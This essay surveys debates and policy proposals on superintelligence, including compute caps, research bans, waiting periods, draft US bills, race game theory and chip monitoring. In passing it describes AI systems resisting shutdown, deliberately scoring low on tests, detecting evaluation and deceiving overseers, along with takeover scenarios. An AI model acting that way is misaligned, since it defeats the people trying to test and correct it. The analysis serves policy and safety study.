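The argument's weakest point is that people would have years to object, a criticism Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He observes that gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and almost none that slows the process, so in them society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have not usually responded to new technology so passively. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door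 but people decide whether to go through it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance may fail because pressure on one institution spreads to the others. The disagreement is partly about timing. Strikes work because employers need workers, and boycotts work because companies need customers. If AI gradually takes over both roles, opposition will be most effective early, when the harm is least obvious. A slow transition gives people longer to organise, but they may feel little urgency until they have lost some of their influence.

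Jedlička expects that people's anticipation of superintelligence could itself cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a social singularity. This could happen even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. A healthy bank can fail if enough customers believe it is about to and withdraw their money. Similarly, a government that wrongly believed its rival was months away from superintelligence might attack the rival's data centres.

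### What if AI is a normal technology?

The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the idea of superintelligence altogether. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he writes that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way. That argument doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is possible. He also dismisses recursive self-improvement as an old trope that lets people avoid technical detail. That complaint is out of date, since researchers now have models of the feedback loop and measurements of how much AI speeds up its own development.

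Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. But they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and prefer to talk about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People became powerful through their tools, not through better brains, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people who use AI to keep up with AI in most fields. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting elections.

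In their view, becoming more capable doesn't automatically make a system powerful, because people decide what to let it do. They give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electric power took about 40 years to show up clearly in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. This argument would still apply however fast AI research became. They therefore agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that an intelligence explosion is not what matters most, but they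 expect a far better outcome.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool for predicting sepsis, but in one study it cites, 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in one year. The adopters that matter most in the group's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large gap in an argument that people will keep power for themselves.

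The same reply mocks the claim that superintelligence is incoherent by comparing intelligence to size. Size isn't a single quantity either, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. The reply also gives a reason to doubt that slow learning from the real world puts a firm limit on AI: people learn to drive with far less practice than self-driving cars have needed.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that even if the effects of AI arrive slowly at first, AI may not keep behaving like earlier technologies. Electricity supports both views to some extent. According to research Smith cites, a new technology raises productivity very quickly in each place where it becomes worth using. The whole economy may take decades to change while individual industries change almost overnight. AI research is probably one of the industries that change early.

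Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out an impact. But the astronomers were right to keep measuring, because finding out early would have mattered if the asteroid had been on course.

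Narayanan and Kapoor's best point is that AI gains power only if people give it power or fail to stop it from taking power. People therefore have a chance to intervene, which Yudkowsky and Soares largely discount. But Kulveit and colleagues describe strong incentives to hand power over. Testing a system on minor tasks is also less reassuring if the system can tell when it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor see deception as an engineering problem that AI can help solve. They may be right, but somebody has to solve it before companies give such systems important responsibilities.

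Forecasts about society deserve particular caution. A companion guide to *AI as Normal Technology* notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, predicted technical progress remarkably well in 2021 but did much worse on its social effects. The same caution applies to predictions that people will keep control of AI, because those are also predictions about society.

### Which hazards belong to the route?

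Humans could lose control to a more capable system with incompatible goals whether that system comes from self-improvement, more chips or a large group of cooperating agents. Other hazards depend on how quickly superintelligence arrives, who does the research or what people expect to happen.

| Hazard | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| A system with incompatible goals takes control, and people can't correct it | The outcome |
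| People lose their economic and political influence | Machines replacing people, even below the level of superintelligence |
| Safety research and lawmaking fall behind | Speed |
| People skip the intermediate systems they could have learned from | Speed and the size of each jump |
| One company or country gains an overwhelming lead | Speed, and who controls the chips |
| A misaligned AI corrupts its successors | AI doing the research, at any speed |
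| Fear of superintelligence leads to conflict | What people believe |

The hazards in the first row are possible on every route but more likely on some than on others. An emulated person would start with human motives, which weakens the second premise. A slow route with many intermediate models gives people more chances to find out whether a system's goals are acceptable before it can resist human intervention.

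How much the route matters depends on how hard it is to give AI acceptable goals. Someone who thinks people would fail 99 per cent of the time after a slow arrival and 99.9 per cent of the time after a fast one has little reason to care which happens, and Yudkowsky and Soares are close to this position. If the chances of failure are instead 5 per cent and 30 per cent, a slow arrival removes five-sixths of the danger. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 10 per cent, so it makes sense for him to care a great deal about how an intelligence explosion unfolds. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk may be zero, in which case the route makes little difference to it.

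## Should rules target superintelligence or the routes to it?

If people could lose control of a superintelligence whichever way it arrives, a ban on superintelligence itself would cover every route. But nobody can test for a superintelligence until somebody has built one, so regulators would have to restrict something they can see earlier, such as chips, training runs or the use of AI in research. Each of these restrictions misses at least one route, so the most detailed proposals for preventing superintelligence restrict several mechanisms at once.

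### Bans on superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published in October 2025. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text, which is one sentence long. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be "done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". It has more than 71,000 signatures.

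Neither condition mentions chips or self-improvement, so the prohibition would apply equally to a system built by scaling. The sentence also leaves open who decides whether a consensus exists and how anyone would enforce the ban.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can destroy or disempower humanity. The ban is permanent, and some reckless violations carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the bill calls for international agreements to prevent superintelligence abroad. The House and Senate versions are both still in committee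 and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, after which supporters would have to reintroduce them.

Former British defence secretary Des Browne argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should ban superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition for a global ban. He thinks states could agree because none of them gains from a technology that nobody can control. This argument depends on governments believing that superintelligence is uncontrollable, because a government that expects to control its own has a strong reason to want one.

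### Why a ban needs a proxy

Drink-driving laws have a similar problem. They are meant to prevent crashes, but the police can't wait for a crash before acting, so the law limits the alcohol in a driver's blood. Officers can check this in advance, though the limit doesn't catch drivers who are sober but exhausted.

A regulator could apply DeepMind's definition only once a system was finished, and by then the system might be able to resist shutdown. A system with bad goals would also have a reason to deliberately score low on the test. And if the superintelligence were a group of copies of one model, its operator could reach superintelligence by running more copies of a model that had already tested below the threshold.

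Legal definitions have the same difficulty. The phrase "most fields" in the Sanders–Casar bill could cover a system that outperforms a typical person at most things but is still far below a superintelligence in DeepMind's sense. The other half of the bill's definition could cover a system that excels only at designing viruses. In both cases, a company might not know that its model was illegal until after training it.

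The bill deals with this by adding rules about mechanisms. It would restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, and would pause the training of models that use at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place. Although the bill has "ban superintelligence" in its title, in practice it would depend on a limit on computing power.

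### Limits on computing power

The most detailed draft treaty comes from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

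DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so these limits would stop anyone from training a similar model the same way. Companies could keep running the models they already have. The restrictions would last until, for example, alignment researchers had several years of success and agreed on methods that would work for a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist and suggest starting with smaller measures to build confidence.

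Training runs are a good target because the largest ones need thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. But a fixed cap on training compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today will fit under a cap of 10^24 in a little over four years. At the more recent estimate of sixfold a year, it will take about two and a half years. The limit on unmonitored chips weakens too. After four years of threefold gains, 16 H100s could do training that takes about 1,300 of them now.

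Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A regulator can lower the cap each year, and the Sanders–Casar bill provides for annual changes to its threshold. But an unexpected breakthrough could still put dangerous training within reach of people nobody was monitoring.

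A cap on training also leaves out the computing power a company uses to run its models. Under such a cap, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, with about 10,000 agents, would have counted the same as one agent answering a question.

### Limits on research

For these reasons, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms. In *Why a research ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue that if people could train powerful AI on ordinary computers, governments would need far more intrusive measures to prevent superintelligence, and those measures would fail sooner. They guess that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all companies, leaving the police and intelligence agencies to deal with the rest.

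That might not be enough. If 0.1 per cent of 10,000 researchers carried on, that would be ten people, and the transformer paper had eight authors. But those eight worked openly at Google with plenty of chips. Ten people in hiding would find it much harder to test an idea at scale.

Scher and colleagues think enforcement is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. Work on specific applications, such as self-driving cars, would stay legal. The precedents are restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research, though AI research doesn't require a material like uranium.

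AI progress since the draft has weakened this part of the plan. Counting researchers works only while people do the research, and the treaty lets existing models keep running. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before AI could automate much of AI research, and warned that after that point governments would also have to control how people run models. AI can now speed up Anthropic's research considerably. A treaty that took effect now would probably need at least some of those controls from the start.

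### Waiting periods and company thresholds

Another approach is to slow the feedback loop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on its risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, he proposed principles for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that one principle is an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait.

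A mandatory waiting period sets a minimum generation time. If each model helps build the next, a 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year, even if training takes no time, and a 90-day wait allows four. By Ord's theorem, a fixed minimum generation time also rules out infinite growth. But it doesn't limit how much each generation improves. Six tenfold improvements in a year would still make AI a million times better on whatever measure they applied to.

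Anthropic has adopted a voluntary version with a wait of only 14 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 links a year, so training time is the tighter limit for now. Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

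Critics think the proposal is too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says the waits are too short and nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. This is a fair description of the waiting period, but Amodei would also let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Strict thresholds could slow progress a great deal, but he doesn't say where they should be set.

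Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably tell what a model might do in future. As a result, they argue, companies would continue dangerous work with official approval.

Companies also set their own thresholds. Anthropic's safety policy has one for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The blog Hyperdimensional notes that Anthropic, in an amended S-1 filing for its share sale, told investors that it might imminently meet this definition. In a further amendment on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Counting expected progress is sensible, because a feedback loop could be running quickly by the time anyone has measured it.

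The threshold has two weaknesses. Anthropic wrote it, interprets it and can change it. It also counts only progress that comes from AI, so a company that doubled its pace by buying more chips would not meet it.

### A limit on how fast AI improves

A draft American law would let the government limit the pace of AI progress, whatever its cause. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, hold companies to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities"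 or on the inputs they use to develop leading models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

The advantage of limiting growth in capability is that the regulator doesn't have to know where the growth comes from. Gains from more chips, a new method or many AI researchers would all show up in the same measurement. The power over inputs is a useful backup, since CAISI could limit computing power if the measurements turned out to be unreliable.

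Existing capability indices favour work that a computer can check, so a company could stay within a limit on how fast capabilities grow while its models got much better at persuasion or planning. Such a limit also delays superintelligence without preventing it. If regulators let measured capability double every year, it would still grow about a thousandfold in ten years.

Timing is a bigger problem for this draft. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the law in January 2027, those measures would not start until July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI able to replace the best human researchers before then, in 2027.

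Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's rival bill, the revised FRONTIER Act, has no binding federal safety standards, though it too would let the government block dangerous models. An approval system for releases could miss a self-improvement loop, because a company can run one entirely on models it never releases.

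A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October was much narrower. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that a judge could halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. A sharp acceleration in research would not meet that test by itself. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI contrasts this draft with Amodei's November essay and says people should judge the company by its lobbying.

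None of these proposals is law. Democrats will control both houses from January, but President Trump opposes binding rules on AI and can veto them. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Democrats will have 56 and at least 259, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if they all voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer so far.

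### Which rule would catch which route

"Yes" in the table means that a rule applies to a route, not that governments could easily enforce it.

| Rule | AI doing AI research | Scaling | New methods that people find | Groups of AI systems | Emulated or enhanced people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence itself | In principle | In principle | In principle | In principle | Depends on the wording |
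| Cap on each training run | Partly | Yes | Only if they need large runs | No | No |
| Control of large stocks of chips | Partly | Yes | Only if they need many chips | Yes | Emulation only |
| Ban on algorithm research | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Ban or waiting period for automated AI research | Yes | No | No | Only groups doing AI research | No |
| Company threshold for AI-driven acceleration | Yes | No | No | Only groups doing AI research | No |
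| Limit on growth in capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the tests cover groups | No |

Much AI progress would continue under a ban on automated research. On METR's central figures, Anthropic's pace of progress would fall from twice its earlier rate to about 1.2 times if AI stopped helping. Companies would also keep buying chips. If hardware and investment kept growing at the rates Genewein and colleagues give, computing power alone would rise almost fourfold a year.

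A ban aimed at AI companies could also miss the hardware loop. AI that designs better chips for Nvidia or TSMC speeds up the next generation of AI, though it isn't doing AI research in the usual sense. Controls on chips would cover this, because somebody still has to make and install the chips.

Rules that target the routes to superintelligence work better in pairs. Scher and colleagues want both a cap on training, to limit scaling, and a ban on research into better algorithms, because either rule alone would leave the other route open. Hardly any of the rules cover brain emulation or human enhancement, but those routes are slow enough that lawmakers could deal with them later.

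### The case against restricting AI-assisted research

Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, agrees that people must keep practical control over AI development and that laws should require it. But it objects to a ban on using AI to make better AI, because technologies have always contributed to their own improvement: smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. A ban would also sacrifice benefits, since the skills that make AI dangerous in chemistry and biology could lead to new materials and medicines.

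Restrictions could also make AI less safe. Companies use AI to watch other AI systems for misbehaviour, find security flaws and study what happens inside models. No human team could read everything that thousands of agents write. If a law banned these uses but companies kept scaling, they would have more powerful models and worse ways of checking them.

This is a strong argument against a complete ban on AI-assisted research, but a weaker one against a waiting period that exempts safety research. Such an exemption would be hard to police. The same post acknowledges that research on alignment and on the inner workings of models can also make them more capable. Companies could label almost anything as safety work, so an auditor would have to look at what the research produced.

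In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) points out that if people handed alignment research over to AI completely, their last piece of alignment work would be building the AI that took over, and they would have to get it right without understanding what came next. He supports using AI to help with the research but calls full reliance on it a "Hail Mary".

The line between help and control is also hard to put into law. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that even the leading companies define the term differently. A ban on any feedback from AI would outlaw what every leading company does now, but companies might easily avoid a ban on full autonomy alone by keeping one person to click "approve". Conitzer compares that person to a judge deciding on bail after a computer has labelled the defendant high-risk. Experienced judges may already be reluctant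 to overrule a simple program, and an engineer would find it harder to overrule a superhuman one.

In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. Members' suggestions ranged from fixing security flaws to ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks they disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes: a stronger version of today's AI, AI that runs factories and robots, or AI whose thinking people can't follow. A law that set conditions for RSI would have to specify which of these outcomes it was guarding against.

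### When a rival might start first

Companies and governments often say that they can't hold back because a rival won't. Conitzer tests this argument with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to start RSI. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1, and each process started does expected damage d to both players.

| Expected damage | Both start | Only you start | Only the rival starts | Neither starts | Your best choice |
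|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1/4, risks add up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 | Start |
| d = 3/4, risks add up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 | Start |
| d = 3/2, risks add up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Don't start |
| d = 3/2, risks don't add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Do what the rival does |

The numbers are your payoffs. When d is 3/4, or anything else between 1/2 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither started. If d is below 1/2, both players gain from starting, and if it is above 1, even a selfish player does worse by starting.

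In the last row, one process is as dangerous as two, perhaps because RSI either always ends in disaster or never does. If your rival has already started, you face the full risk anyway and may as well have the benefit, but if your rival holds back, you should too. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark, but it would be much more sensible for neither to light any. He suspects the habit of pushing ahead with less dangerous AI could lead people to the bad outcome.

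An agreement needs inspections and penalties if the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by cheating. Inspections may be enough if it is more like the flammable house, where neither side wants to cheat as long as it trusts the other. Conitzer expects the real situation to fall somewhere between the two.

His game also assumes that everyone is safe if nobody starts RSI. If either player could reach a dangerous superintelligence by scaling instead, the payoff for holding back would be below zero, and an agreement about RSI alone would not secure the good outcome.

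Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, avoid this problem by modelling a moratorium on superintelligence by any route. Two states choose to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The choice depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much winning is worth, how uncertain the technology is and how bad a catastrophe would be. Four situations are possible:

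- Both states pause, because the catastrophe would be so bad that winning isn't worth the risk.
- Both race, because they fear losing more than they fear the catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would rather pause together, but each needs to trust the other.
- The leader pauses, and the weaker state races to catch up.

A moratorium can therefore be in a state's own interest. As a rough guide, if a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, the expected harm from a 15 per cent chance of it outweighs the whole benefit of winning. But whether a state prefers a moratorium depends on how bad its government thinks the catastrophe would be, and the model can't determine that. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. The result is best read as a reply to the claim that states will always race, not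 as a forecast that they will stop.

### Monitoring several routes at once

Chips are the most useful thing to monitor, because scaling, automated research, large groups of agents and brain emulation all need many of them. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and whether a company is using them to train models or to run them, because a company might suddenly run many more research agents without training a new model. Scher and colleagues propose starting with on-site inspectors and later building tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips. They also propose searching for chips that companies already own, because a secret project could use those.

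Records inside AI companies would show what the chips are for. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. Anthropic has already publicly reported that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI or don't specify what to report. They suggest that outside evaluators could test models before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies.

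Regular capability tests would catch progress from sources that nobody thought to monitor, especially if evaluators tested groups of different sizes as well as single models. An unexpected jump in the results would give a regulator reason to investigate even if chips and spending looked normal. A new method that a small team develops on a few computers would be the hardest to detect, and only intelligence work or a whistleblower would be likely to reveal it early.

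Monitoring gives governments power they could misuse. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow down every company except one it favours. Scher and colleagues accept that keeping track of chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they think a race in which perhaps one to ten people end up controlling a superintelligence would be worse.

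Supporters and opponents of bans often agree on monitoring. Amodei, Hyperdimensional and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act all support placing outside evaluators in the leading companies. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told those companies to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, though only under voluntary commitments. Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protections could win enough votes in Congress to override a veto, which is much less likely for a limit on how fast AI improves.
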